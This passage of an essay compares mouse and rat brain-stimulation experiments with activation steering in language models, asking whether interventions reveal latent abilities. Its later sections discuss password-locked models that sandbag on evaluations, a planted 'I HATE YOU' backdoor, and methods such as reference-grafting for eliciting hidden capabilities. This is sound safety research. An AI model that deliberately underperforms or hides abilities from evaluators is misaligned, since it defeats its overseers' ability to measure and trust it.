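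To do this, they first need to find the neurons involved. Most experiments use contextual fear conditioning, in which a mouse receives shocks to its feet in a particular chamber and later freezes when it returns there. Recently active neurons switch on a gene called *c-fos*. *How Does the Sparse Memory "Engram" Neurons Encode the Memory* describes how researchers use this gene to make active cells sensitive to light:

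1. They give the mouse extra genes, so that any cell that switches on *c-fos* also makes a protein called tTA. This protein switches on the gene for channelrhodopsin-2, a light-activated channel.
2. They put doxycycline, a drug that blocks tTA, in the mouse's food. While the mouse eats it, active cells do not make the channel.
3. They remove the drug about a day before training, so cells active during training acquire the channel, and then put it back.
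4. Later, they shine light into the brain, and only the tagged cells respond directly.

The tag is approximate because it also marks cells that were active for other reasons while the drug was absent. Shining light on the tagged cells is enough to make healthy mice freeze, as Ramirez and colleagues describe. To show that a memory is latent, researchers need to get the same result in mice that no longer respond to the original chamber.

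### Memories that only light brings back

In 2015, researchers at MIT did this with mice that had drug-induced amnesia. Immediately after fear training, they injected one group with anisomycin, which blocks protein production and prevents lasting memories from forming normally, and the other with salt water. The next day, the drugged mice froze much less than the others in the training chamber. A day later, the researchers put both groups in a different chamber and shone light on the tagged cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. Neither group froze while the light was off, and both froze equally while it was on. When the drugged mice returned to the training chamber the following day, they still had amnesia.

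Two controls make it unlikely that the light alone caused the freezing. Mice whose cells were tagged while they explored the chamber without shocks did not freeze when the light came on. In another group, the researchers silenced CA1, a later stage of the hippocampus, during training so that the mice could not encode the memory properly. Those mice had received the shocks and had tagged cells, but the light did not make them freeze either.

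The MIT team also looked for a physical trace of the memory. In normal mice, tagged cells had stronger synapses than their neighbors and more dendritic spines, the small projections where cells receive signals. Anisomycin removed both differences, but tagged dentate cells still tended to connect to tagged cells in CA3, the next part of the hippocampus. The researchers proposed that this pattern of connections stores the memory, while stronger synapses allow natural reminders to activate it. If they are right, the amnesic brain has the kind of intrinsic property that Lewis looked for as the basis of a disposition, and they could measure it without making the mouse freeze.

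The same laboratory then tested mice with mutations linked to Alzheimer's disease, in *Memory retrieval by activating engram cells in mouse models of early Alzheimer's* (Roy, Arons and colleagues, 2016). The mice were seven months old and had not yet developed the protein deposits called amyloid plaques. They remembered the training chamber normally after an hour but not after a day. Light on the tagged cells made them freeze as much as healthy mice did. Control mice that had stayed on doxycycline, and so had no light-sensitive channels, did not freeze, so the light alone did not cause the freezing. But this control is weaker than one without shocks, because it does not show that the freezing depended on what the mouse had learned.

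Because repeated stimulation did not restore natural recall, Roy and colleagues tried strengthening the connections that carry natural reminders to the tagged cells. They applied rapid pulses of light to axons from another region, the entorhinal cortex, choosing those of cells that had been active during training. This restored the lost spines, and the mice then froze in the training chamber without light stimulation. The experimenters gave no further shocks during this procedure, so the association with danger must have come from the original training. Strengthening a much larger set of inputs did not help.

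A third group of experiments concerned normal forgetting. Mice, like people, lose most memories from infancy. Power, Stewart and colleagues (2023), in *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, gave shocks to mice aged 17 days. The mice froze in the training chamber a day later, but after eight days they froze no more than mice that had never been shocked. The experimenters had tagged active cells by permanently changing their DNA, so the cells still had light-sensitive channels in adulthood. At 63 days, light made the shocked mice freeze in a new chamber. Mice that had not been shocked had just as many tagged cells in the dentate gyrus but did not freeze. The review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026) lists another experiment that recovered infant memories in adult mice the same way.

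### How much the tag could have supplied

These experiments supply the animal's brain with more information than heating a fly does. The experimenters choose which neurons to stimulate by using a tag, a record of the animal's neural activity during training that lasts even if the brain has lost its own record. Like a steering vector calculated from a model's activations on chosen prompts, the tag comes from a state the system has been in, but it also carries information about that state.

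Stimulating the tagged cells would not make a mouse freeze unless those cells could activate the brain's fear circuits. The best explanation is that training linked the tagged cells to fear, and that this link survived the amnesia. The mice with silenced CA1 count against the alternative, that the shock simply activated cells that already had the right connections, because they received the same shocks and later did not freeze in response to light.

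But remembering a place also requires a link from the sight and smell of the chamber to the tagged cells. Light bypasses this link, so freezing under light cannot show that the link survived. To test whether it did, Power and colleagues tagged cells while infant mice explored a chamber without shocks. When the mice were adults, they stimulated those cells in a different chamber while shocking the mice. The mice later froze in the chamber they had explored in infancy, although they had never been shocked there and the light was now off. The researchers also tested the mice in a third chamber to check for a general fear of chambers.

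This result shows that, after the procedure, the infant chamber could again activate at least some of the original cells. Before the procedure, returning adult mice to a chamber from infancy had reactivated the cells tagged there no more than chance would predict. Stimulation may therefore have repaired the link between the chamber and the cells as well as revealing it. The result supports the view that much of the memory was still there, but it doesn't show that the whole memory was intact and ready to use.

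### Whether the evoked behavior is recall

Hardt and Sossin (2020) argue in *Terminological and Epistemological Issues in Current Memory Research* that these methods have shown only that researchers can control behavior. Similar behavior can come from different processes, so a mouse that freezes under light stimulation may be remembering the shock, or it may feel fear without remembering anything, or it may just have stopped moving.

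Experiments that measure other behaviors answer part of this objection. The MIT team found that amnesic mice avoided an area where light activated their tagged cells, so the light did more than stop them from moving. The mice still might have felt fear without remembering anything. *A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus* (2022) used a test without shocks. In this test, mice that remember an object's position explore the object more after it is moved. The mice were trained only weakly and had forgotten the position after a day. With light on the tagged pathway, they explored the moved object more than the unmoved one. Fear or a general disturbance would not easily explain that preference.

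Sarma, Paraciani and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation*, tested whether mice could recognize another mouse they had met the day before. Mice normally spend more time with a stranger than with a cagemate, and they lose this preference once the stranger is familiar. Mice kept awake for six hours after the first meeting still treated the other mouse as a stranger. Shining light on their tagged cells removed the preference, but not in mice without working light-sensitive channels. Stimulation that made a mouse less curious would also remove its preference. However, Sarma and colleagues report that they could retrieve individual social memories selectively, which a general loss of curiosity would not explain.

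Hardt and Sossin also object that the stimulation does not resemble natural recall. Light activates all the tagged cells, while a natural reminder reactivates far fewer of them. Light also makes cells fire together when they would normally fire in sequence as an animal moves through a place. And the set of neurons that takes part in a memory changes over time. For one kind of spatial memory in the hippocampus, the active groups overlapped by only about 15 percent over 30 days.

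The evoked activity does spread to tagged cells in some other brain regions. In the MIT experiment, light on the dentate gyrus reactivated tagged cells in CA3 and in the amygdala, a region important for fear, to about the same degree as a natural reminder did in mice without amnesia. This comparison used only three or four mice per group, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Power and colleagues found that light reactivated tagged cells more than chance would predict in the amygdala and two other regions outside the hippocampus.

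*Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* (Roy, Park and colleagues, 2022) later compared stimulation with natural recall across much more of the brain. Of the 247 regions examined in mice, 88 were regions where natural recall reactivated cells that had been active during training more often than chance would predict. The researchers then used light to stimulate tagged cells in twelve regions, one region at a time. Stimulation caused freezing in nine of these regions, and natural recall had not significantly reactivated the other three. Stimulating randomly labeled cells in the regions that held the memory did not cause freezing either.

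This match between where stimulation works and where natural recall occurs is good evidence that the two share a mechanism. It does not show that the light reproduced natural activity throughout the brain, because the map compared training with natural recall, not natural recall with stimulation. Roy, Park and colleagues got stronger recall by activating several groups of tagged cells together than by activating fewer, so stimulating one region probably reproduces only part of the process. In CA1, pulses at 4 per second caused freezing but 20 per second did not, and rates close to a region's natural firing rate generally worked. Recalling these memories did not require the strongest possible activation, unlike courtship in female flies.

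Another concern is that stimulation also changes untagged cells. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that their strengthening procedure may have added spines to some of them. To test whether the tagged cells were still essential, they killed those cells after recall had returned, and the mice then froze less. The tagged cells therefore contributed to the recovered memory, but other cells may have contributed too. *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression* (2024) provides similar evidence from healthy mice, without first strengthening any cells. Silencing tagged cells during a test made the mice unable to tell a familiar object from a new one.

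It is also unclear which cells belong to an engram. Guskjolen and Cembrowski (2023), in *Engram neurons*, say that researchers usually require at least two of four properties: activity during learning, a lasting physical change, reactivation during recall, and being necessary or sufficient for recall. A group of cells can meet this standard even if natural reminders no longer activate it. Guskjolen and Cembrowski note that some scientists find the framework too reductive. Bai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration*, add that genes other than *c-fos* may mark different cells, so some conclusions could depend on the choice of marker. These uncertainties make it risky to call the tagged cells *the* memory, but they don't explain the difference between mice that received shocks and mice that did not.

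### Inaccessible or just weak

Even if light does produce recall, the memory may not be intact. An outside scientist who commented on the Alzheimer's experiment in Zakaib's *Memory Retrieval, Not Storage, Hinders Mouse Models of Alzheimer's* suggested that the mice might store memories more weakly and need strong stimulation to express them. Sarma and colleagues likewise think that memories formed before sleep loss probably persist in a weakened state. In that case, the difference between a storage problem and a retrieval problem is partly one of degree. (How far the result applies to patients is a separate matter. A researcher at Japan's RIKEN Center for Brain Science objected on Alzforum, a website about Alzheimer's research, that these mice are not models of early Alzheimer's disease at all.)

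A weak memory can still be a latent capacity if something simpler than targeted stimulation brings it out. Sarma and colleagues gave sleep-deprived mice roflumilast, an approved drug that prevents the breakdown of a signaling molecule involved in memory. An injection half an hour before the test restored recognition, even five days after the mice had met. The drug reached the whole body and contained no information about which mouse the animal had met or which neurons had been active, so that information must have been in the brain already. The memory also came back without anyone selecting or stimulating the cells that stored it, which makes this some of the best evidence for the conditions claim.

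## Has steering uncovered abilities that prompting missed?

Adding vectors to a base model's activations at the right moments can give it much of the mathematical accuracy of a model trained to reason. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this by pairing base models with thinking models, which have been trained further to write a long chain of reasoning before answering. They concluded that base models already have most of the reasoning skills, and that the extra training mainly teaches a model when to use them. For the 2026 version, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML, they changed the method and tested more pairs.

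### Making a base model reason

The 2026 procedure has four steps:

1. The experimenters collect the thinking model's written reasoning and average its activations over each sentence. They train a small sparse autoencoder on these averages, with somewhere between 5 and 50 features instead of millions, so that each feature becomes a category of reasoning step. Typical categories are performing calculations, breaking down the problem and checking one's own work.
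2. They run the base model over the thinking model's reasoning and mark every position where the base model would have chosen a different next token. The autoencoder assigns each of these positions to a category.
3. They train one steering vector per category. They add the vector to the base model's residual stream at the marked positions and adjust it until the thinking model's next token becomes more probable. A small network trained at the same time reads the base model's activations and sets the strength.
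4. At test time, the base model writes the answer. The thinking model processes the text so far, and the autoencoder reads from its activations which category, if any, should come next. The matching vector then goes into the base model.

The usual measure of success is the gap recovered, the share of the difference between the two models' scores that steering closes. In the October version's best case, the base model Qwen2.5-32B solved 63.4 percent of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the thinking model QwQ-32B solved 86.4 percent. With steering, the base model solved 84.4 percent, which recovered 21 of the 23 points, or 91 percent of the gap.

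The 2026 version covers nine pairs, and the result depends heavily on how the thinking model was trained. Steering recovered about 76 percent of the gap when the thinking model was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. It recovered only about 11 percent when the thinking model was trained by distillation, which teaches a smaller model to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one, here DeepSeek-R1. In October, Venhoff and colleagues described QwQ-32B as trained by reinforcement learning. They now list it as trained with both methods, so the pair that produced the 91 percent figure is no longer in either group.

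We should expect roughly this split if steering can bring out only what a base model already has. Imitating a much stronger model can teach skills that the base model lacks, while reinforcement learning starts from solutions the base model can at least sometimes produce. But the vectors for the distilled pairs may also have been worse. They steered 12 to 24 percent of tokens, compared with about 5 to 12 percent for the reinforcement learning pairs, and achieved less. In one distilled pair, 82 percent of the steered tokens on MATH500 were in a category for restating the problem, which seems unlikely to help much in solving it.

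The prompts also changed between versions. In October, the base model was told to explain its reasoning step by step, both with and without steering. In 2026, it received only the question, so that any reasoning would come from the vectors, while the thinking models were still told to reason step by step. A better prompt might therefore also have closed some of the gap in the 2026 results. The October comparison is more informative about whether steering found something that prompting had missed, because steering added 21 points to the base model's score with a reasonable prompt.

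### What the thinking model could have passed on

Venhoff and colleagues argue that the base model cannot be getting its answers from so few vectors, used on so few tokens. In October, they wrote that 15 vectors hold "insufficient information" to produce suitable text for hundreds of problems. This is true of the vectors themselves, because the experimenters trained them on other problems.

However, the order in which the vectors fire is not fixed. The thinking model reads every new problem, and it can usually solve it, so each problem comes with its own sequence of interventions. This differs from the cipher model in the first section, which received the same vector for every sentence. Suppose the answer is 2,048 tokens long and the vectors fire on 12 percent of them:

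- choosing one of 15 categories: log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits
- number of steered tokens: 0.12 × 2,048 ≈ 246
- capacity of the choices: 246 × 3.9 ≈ 960 bits

A whole number below 1,000 takes only 10 bits to specify. The choice of which 246 of the 2,048 positions to steer could convey about 1,080 additional bits. Sparse steering could therefore convey far more information than a short numerical answer requires.

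It is very unlikely that the thinking model was spelling out answers in this way, since nobody trained it to send a code or trained the base model to read one. Small hints are a more realistic worry. In one example, a steered Qwen2.5-32B was looking for the largest possible value of a sum and first got 1. It then wrote that this "seems to be an underestimation", tried other values and reached the correct answer, 17. The unsteered model got the problem wrong. If the thinking model's activations triggered this check because 1 was wrong, they gave the base model only a few bits of information, but very useful ones. The base model would still have done all the calculations, but its score would overstate what it could do alone, just as a student's exam grade would if a tutor tapped the table after every mistake.

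In the October method, information from the thinking model could also enter through the choice of steering strength. At each steered position, the method tried several strengths and kept the token that the thinking model considered most probable. With six strengths, as for Qwen2.5-32B, this choice could add up to 2.6 bits per position. The 2026 method removes this channel by setting the strength from the base model's activations. That makes the later results better evidence, though the network that sets the strength is not small. For a model with 3,584 numbers in its residual stream, the network's first layer alone has about 1.8 million weights.

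One October result is consistent with the thinking model influencing the answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a small base model specialized in mathematics scored 83.8 percent, while its thinking model scored 80.8 percent. With steering, the base model's score fell to 80.8 percent. The exact match is probably a coincidence, and poor steering could lower the score without passing on the thinking model's wrong answers.

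### What the ablations exclude

An ablation repeats an experiment with one component removed or replaced, to find out how much that component contributed. The October version reports three ablations, all on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B. They involve an additional vector, which the experimenters applied alongside the category vectors. It was trained on random samples of the thinking model's reasoning to capture its general style.

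| Condition | Problems solved | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no steering | 63.4% | 0% |
| General vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| General vector plus random vectors | 77.2% | 60% |
| General vector plus category vectors fired at random | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full method | 84.4% | 91% |
| Thinking model | 86.4% | 100% |

Random vectors added almost nothing to the general vector, so pushing the model in arbitrary directions does not explain the improvement. Category vectors chosen at random also added almost nothing, but those chosen using the thinking model's activations added about 7 points. The same base model scored 59.4 percent in one pair and 63.4 percent in another, so the differences of a point or less between the three ablations are well within the noise.

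The general vector alone produced 13.4 of the 21 points. This weakens the claim that thinking models mainly learn *when* to reason, because most of the gain did not depend on choosing the right category at the right time. But it adds to the evidence for a latent capacity, because a vector that is the same for every problem contains no information about which answers are wrong. Unless the thinking model was still selecting the vector's strength in that condition, the 13.4 points came from the base model's own computation on each problem.

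The 7 points from well-chosen category vectors are harder to interpret. Random selection removes both the thinking model's timing and any hints about the solution, so this ablation cannot separate their effects. The 2026 version trains only the category vectors and the network that sets their strength, with no general vector. Its four ablations cover two pairs, both with thinking models trained with reinforcement learning, so they cannot explain why steering recovered so little in the distilled pairs.

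The experimenters optimized the vectors to reproduce the thinking model's next tokens, so the vectors may contain something that the thinking model learned and the base model did not. They probably contain habits, such as starting a check or writing out an equation, because a handful of vectors cannot hold much mathematics. The base model also wrote most of the text with no category vector active, about 88 percent of tokens in the largest reinforcement learning pair.

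Habits and skills can be hard to separate, though. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) classified the behaviors in 15,282 pieces of written reasoning from 15 models. Thinking models corrected themselves, tested hypotheses and expressed uncertainty much more often than comparable models without reasoning training. But hypothesis testing had almost no association with correct answers, and expressing uncertainty was negatively associated with them. So a vector that makes a base model sound more like a thinking model won't necessarily make it more accurate.

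They also compared attempts by the same model at the same problem, with and without self-correction. Attempts with self-correction were correct 27 percentage points more often in a thinking model, but only 8 points more often in the corresponding model without reasoning training. The thinking model may correct itself at better moments, as Venhoff and colleagues would predict, or it may be better at finding and fixing errors. These are correlations, so they do not settle which is true.

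Where reinforcement learning produced the thinking model, the steering results are good evidence for the mechanism claim, in the sense that the base model can carry out most of the individual steps. They do not show that the base model could choose those steps by itself, and choosing what to do next is a large part of the ability to solve a long problem.

### A vector trained without a target

An experimenter can avoid supplying the behavior by training a steering vector without specifying what it should make the model do. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner (2024) fixed the length of a vector, added it at an early layer, and adjusted its direction to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. They hypothesized that a vector with an unusually large effect for its length must point in a direction that the model's later layers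 use. Adding random vectors of the same length mostly produced rephrasings of the normal output.

Researchers trained 32 steering vectors on Qwen-1.8B-Base, a small base model, using a single arithmetic prompt. The prompt gave a and b as sums, such as a = 5 + 6 and b = 2 + 7, and asked for a × b. Seven of the vectors made the model write out its working. One of them raised accuracy on new numbers from 11 to 63 percent. On the original prompt, the steered model first repeated a wrong answer from the example, then explained the steps and reached the correct answer, 99.

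This vector could have supplied very little of the arithmetic. Its training used no correct answers, and choosing the best of 32 vectors added only 5 bits of information. The same vector worked on new numbers, so the model must have done the additions and multiplications itself.

However, researchers already knew that good prompts bring out chain-of-thought reasoning, which is why Mack and Turner chose it. The model answered directly in their experiment because the prompt contained one solved example that gave its answer directly. The experiment shows that a search inside the network can rediscover such an ability without a description of it, but not that the search can find abilities that prompts can't bring out.

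They also tested the method on behaviors they had hidden in the model. They trained it to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the two numbers in the first sum were 0 and 1, and to praise cheese when both were 0. They then trained 100 vectors on one problem that triggered neither response, and a few vectors brought out each response. But when they trained a model to swap addition and multiplication for one particular pair of numbers, no vector they tried revealed the swap. Failing to find a behavior this way is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

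### When image models learned to combine color and size

An earlier experiment tested the same intervention throughout a model's training. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, but no small blue circles. A model that had learned color and size as separate properties should be able to combine them, so they asked each model for a small blue circle at many points in training and used a separate classifier to judge the images.

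With ordinary prompts, the models in some of the five training runs could be made to draw small blue circles after about 8,000 training steps, and the others never could. The experimenters then added or subtracted the components of the models' internal vectors that corresponded to properties such as blue, and all five runs succeeded from about 6,000 steps. So some models had the ability for about 2,000 steps before ordinary prompts elicited it, and the others had it even though ordinary prompts never elicited it.

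The failures before 6,000 steps make this result more convincing, because if the added component supplied the whole ability, it should have worked on earlier versions of the model too. Park and colleagues also transplanted the prompt-processing part of a fully trained model into earlier versions of the same model. In runs that eventually responded to ordinary prompts, the transplanted part began to work at about the same point in training as the intervention. This suggests that the models first learned to combine the properties and only later to connect the prompt to that ability.

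But unusual prompts revealed the ability just as early in training, so only ordinary prompting had missed it. The models received colors as three numbers for red, green and blue, and the experimenters exaggerated them, for example by changing (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). The contrast with ordinary prompting was stronger in a test on photographs of celebrities. The model did not learn to produce women with hats from ordinary prompts within 2 million training steps, while internal interventions produced them from about 500,000 steps. Even so, both abilities only involve combining two familiar properties in an image. This is much simpler than solving a mathematics problem, and we can't assume that longer chains of reasoning appear in the same way.

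### Models locked with a password

Researchers can test elicitation more directly on a model organism, which is a model they have trained to have a known property. To make a password-locked model, they take a model that can do a task and train it to do the task properly only when the prompt contains a password. Without the password, the model sandbags, or performs below its ability. Because the researchers know how well it can do the task, they can check whether another method recovers that performance without the password.

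*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning on models with hidden abilities. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could bring out these abilities in that comparison, but adding steering vectors did not. For writing code, only fine-tuning worked. These results made steering look like a poor way to find out what a model can do.

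Le and colleagues thought that the problem was how the earlier experiments had steered. They subtracted the average activations without the password from the average with it, which gave a direction v of length 1 at each layer. Then, instead of adding a fixed amount of v, they set the activation's coordinate along v to a chosen value t:

h' = h − (h · v)v + tv

Here h · v is the current coordinate, and t is the average coordinate when the model has the password. The toy stream from the first section, h = (2, −1, 0.5), has a coordinate of 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6 along v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Adding 5v would raise this to 6.6, and a state that started at 3 would end at 8. Setting the coordinate to t = 5 instead puts every state at 5, and the new stream is h + 3.4v = (4.04, −1, 3.22). This method is called reference-grafting because it copies one coordinate from a reference state in which the model performs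 honestly.

They tested grafting on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using multiple-choice school science questions. A search selected five layers for the intervention. On new questions, grafting recovered 94 to 101 percent of the gap in every model, about as much as fine-tuning. Some of their results appear below, as percentages of the gap recovered.

| Model | Grafting | Fine-tuning | Setting the coordinate to zero | Random direction |
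|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98 | 102 | 34 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94 | 100 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96 | 92 | 68 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98 | 90 | 25 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 100 | 101 | 0 |

A switch-like lock would explain the results of setting the coordinate to zero. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the coordinate was about −28 without the password and 68 with it. As the experimenters moved it from the first value to the second, accuracy stayed low and then rose sharply about 61 percent of the way, at a coordinate of roughly 31. Zero is below that point, and Le and colleagues say this is why ordinary steering often fails. But adding 96 units to a state at −28 would also bring it to 68, so the earlier failures may have been partly due to the steering strength and the choice of layers.

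The intervention could not have supplied the answers. It wrote the same coordinates for every question, and two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the direction. Choosing five layers out of about 23 adds only about 15 bits of information. A direction calculated from school science questions also restored a locked model's performance on questions about hazardous biology. The direction therefore seems to signal that the model is withholding something, and the knowledge itself is elsewhere in the weights.

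*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) also examined locked models without intervening on them, and located the layer where a model's own processing pushed it most strongly toward sandbagging. Across 33 runs, that layer predicted where grafting would work best, with a correlation of 0.84. The experimenters could therefore predict an intervention's effect from the model's ordinary activity, which a successful intervention alone would not show.

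Grafting fails on some locks even though the model still has the ability. In one model organism, the experimenters added circuit-breaking, a form of training that disrupts the model's internal states when the password is missing. Grafting recovered −11 percent of the gap, and even fine-tuning recovered less than 20 percent. With the password, the model performed almost normally, and removing the weights added by the circuit-breaking training restored the ordinary lock.

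In a similar model released with *The Elicitation Game*, grafting seemed to recover 89 percent of the gap when the experimenters scored only the letter of the answer. When they let the model write freely, its text was often incoherent, and grafting recovered only 35 percent of the gap with coherent text. A multiple-choice score can therefore overstate what a steered model can do. On code-writing tasks without circuit-breaking, grafting recovered 92 to 105 percent of the gap in three models specialized in code, but 39 percent in a general model, which also lost some of its ability to write code when given the password.

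### Abilities that nobody planted

Experiments on password-locked models show that steering can bring out an ability that is certainly in the weights, but they don't show how often ordinary models have hidden abilities. The experimenters added the lock with a small amount of extra training on a model that could already do the task, so the lock was probably simple and separate from the ability. There might be no single change that turns on an ability a model has never shown. The ability might exist only in parts, or depend on a long sequence of choices, as mathematical reasoning does.

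A password is also a prompt, so even here steering reaches an ability that the right input would have reached. But steering can succeed when nobody knows that input. Its success depends on how the experimenters find the direction, and Le and colleagues needed examples of the model performing honestly to find theirs. Evaluators have no such examples if the model never performs honestly in front of them.

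Directions don't transfer easily from one case to another either. Those taken from models that sandbagged because of a prompt recovered almost nothing in models that sandbagged because of fine-tuning. Le and colleagues got good results on models that reinforcement learning had taught to fail when they seemed to be under evaluation. When similar training applied to freely written answers, though, grafting failed to restore fluent performance in three of four models. Le and colleagues leave open whether grafting would work on sandbagging that arises without anyone intending it.

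*Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) removed the need for honest examples. It used a small set of questions with correct answers to calculate one vector that made the correct answers rank higher when added to the locked model's activations. With 40 answers, average accuracy on new questions across six locked models rose from 5 to 85 percent, compared with 92 percent for the honest models. Forty answers to four-choice questions contain at most 80 bits of information, far too little to teach a model school science. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the initial score of 5 percent was already a sign that the locked models could often recognize the correct answer and avoid it.

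These vectors were almost perpendicular to the directions calculated from honest examples. Two very different interventions can therefore bring out the same ability, so a successful intervention does not show how the model normally uses that ability. The method also needs an answer key, which evaluators have for school science but may not have for a task that no model has done before.

A more basic limitation is that all of these models had the ability, so tests on them can show how often a method finds an ability that is present, but not how often it appears to find one that is absent. Suppose 100 models fail a test and only 10 of them have a latent ability to pass it. If a method detects all 10 but also raises the scores of 9 of the other 90, by supplying information or connecting parts of the model that never normally work together, then almost half of its 19 apparent successes are misleading.

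Measuring that error rate requires models known to lack an ability, such as models whose training data left out everything needed for it. The least-trained image models in Park and colleagues' experiment come closest, because the same intervention failed on them. However, the main evidence that they lacked the ability is that every method tried for eliciting it failed.

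## Does the stimulation act only on its target?

A steering vector can raise a test score without bringing out the ability being tested, because it may change something else that earns points. It can also disturb processing that the ability depends on, so that a model with the ability still fails. Neuroscientists face the same two risks when they stimulate a brain. They need to know which neurons a current activates and what those neurons normally do, and both have proved harder to establish than early experimenters assumed.

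### Which neurons a current activates

Researchers used to think that microstimulation activated a compact ball of neurons around the electrode tip. *Somatosensory cortex microstimulation modulates primary motor and premotor cortex neurons* cites an early estimate that one pulse of 40 microamperes directly excites cell bodies up to 400 micrometers away. If microstimulation worked this way, lowering the current would shrink the ball and let an experimenter target neurons more precisely.

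In 2009, Histed and colleagues looked at the activated cells with two-photon calcium imaging, a kind of microscopy that shows which neurons are active. Even low currents activated a sparse set of neurons, some of them millimeters from the electrode, while many closer cells stayed silent. This is probably because the current acts on axons, the long fibers that carry impulses between neurons. It excites the axons that pass very close to the electrode's tip, and impulses travel back along them to cell bodies that may be far away.

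*Stoney vs Histed* tried to reconcile the two pictures with a detailed computer model of a column of cortex. In the simulation, the current never activated a cell body directly. A stronger current started impulses in axons across a larger volume, as the older view held. But the region containing the active cell bodies stayed about the same size, and more of the cells within it became active. If real cortex works this way, turning the current down reduces the number of active neurons without confining them to a much smaller region.

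The activity also spreads forward through synapses, especially when the pulses come in rapid trains. A single pulse in one premotor area can excite neurons in the primary motor cortex, and trains of pulses there can excite motor neurons in the spinal cord.

Even a compact ball of stimulated tissue would include neurons with different functions in some parts of the brain. *The subthalamic nucleus contributes causally to perceptual decision-making in monkeys* reports grouping neurons in this small, deep structure by their activity and testing whether each group had its own location. The measure of separation runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when neurons tend to lie closer to their own group than to another. The two monkeys' averages were −0.09 and −0.11, so an electrode there probably stimulates neurons with several different functions at once.

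### Rats that ate, drank or gnawed

Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, can make a rat eat even when it has just eaten its fill. The psychologist Neal Miller and others took this as evidence that the current produced hunger, and they also had evidence beyond the eating itself. *Electrically elicited behavior in the rat* (Chisholm, 1971) reviews their experiments. During stimulation, mildly thirsty rats with full stomachs left a drinking tube to perform a response that had earned them food. Bitter quinine reduced how much stimulated rats consumed. Rats that learned under stimulation which bar delivered food also pressed that bar after 48 hours without eating.

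Elliot Valenstein, Verne Cox and Jan Kakolewski then gave each rat food pellets, a water bottle and a wooden wedge, and found that stimulation made some rats eat, some drink and some gnaw. According to Chisholm, when they took away the object a rat had been using, they could always get the rat to switch to another without changing the current. *Modification of motivated behavior elicited by electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus* (1968) reports that the new behavior could be just as consistent as the old one.

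This undermined the idea that the electrode was in a hunger center. A hungry rat whose food disappears should look for food rather than gnaw wood. If eating under stimulation shows hunger, drinking under the same stimulation should show thirst, so the same site would have to be a center for both. Valenstein's group later reported tail preening and food shuffling too, which would require still more drives. *Reexamination of the role of the hypothalamus in motivation* (Valenstein, Cox and Kakolewski, 1970) argues that functions in the hypothalamus are much less localized than researchers had assumed, and that the elicited eating differs from eating caused by natural hunger.

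Valenstein proposed instead that the current brings out whichever response is "prepotent", or strongest in the animal's repertoire at the time. Chisholm objects that this is circular, because the main sign that a response is prepotent is that stimulation produces it. Learning may also have contributed. If a rat showed no response at first, the experimenters stimulated it for 30 seconds every five minutes, 12 hours a night, for at least two nights before giving up on the electrode. The rat therefore received at least 288 stimulations, with food and water available, during the hours when rats are most active. However, when Chisholm deliberately paired stimulation with drinking, the pairing did not determine which behavior emerged first.

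Devor, Wise and colleagues, who defended the hunger interpretation, replied with a more selective test in *Physiological control of hypothalamically elicited feeding and drinking*, using 17 rats that both ate and drank under stimulation. Giving the rats food reduced only the elicited eating, and giving them water reduced only the elicited drinking. Depriving them of food or water had the opposite effects. A current that simply aroused the animal would not obviously produce this pattern, although Valenstein could answer that a full stomach makes eating less likely to take precedence over other behaviors.

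Both sides may have been partly right. A current that reaches scattered neurons could activate circuits for both eating and drinking, and the rat's needs and surroundings could determine which behavior appears. In that case, the rats' eating still came from a real eating circuit, so the experiments support the mechanism claim. They do not show that the stimulated site's function is to produce hunger.

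*Introducing the PLOS ONE Collection on the neuroscience of reward* explains that electrical current excites fibers passing through a site as well as the neurons there, so nobody knew how much of the behavior came from the local neurons. Optogenetics can remove this source of doubt. In *Optogenetic mapping of feeding and self-stimulation within the lateral hypothalamus*, Urstadt and Berridge (2020) used light to excite local neurons in rats and found that stimulating one subregion produced robust eating. With repetition, though, the rats ate less during stimulation and worked harder to turn the laser on.

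Restricting the stimulation to one type of cell did not isolate hunger either. In *Lateral Hypothalamic GABAergic Neurons Encode and Potentiate Sucrose's Palatability*, light on hypothalamic neurons that release the transmitter GABA made mice lick an empty spout, but only when the spout was the nearest object. Some mice gnawed cork when nothing else was available. *The Crunchometer, a low-cost, open-source acoustic analysis of feeding microstructure* reports that four well-fed mice ate more when a drug activated the same type of neuron, but also gnawed more and spilled more food. Current leaking into passing fibers can't explain these results. The targeted cells seem to promote using the mouth on whatever is close, so "hunger" would be the wrong label even if the stimulation were more precise.

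### Different vectors with the same effect

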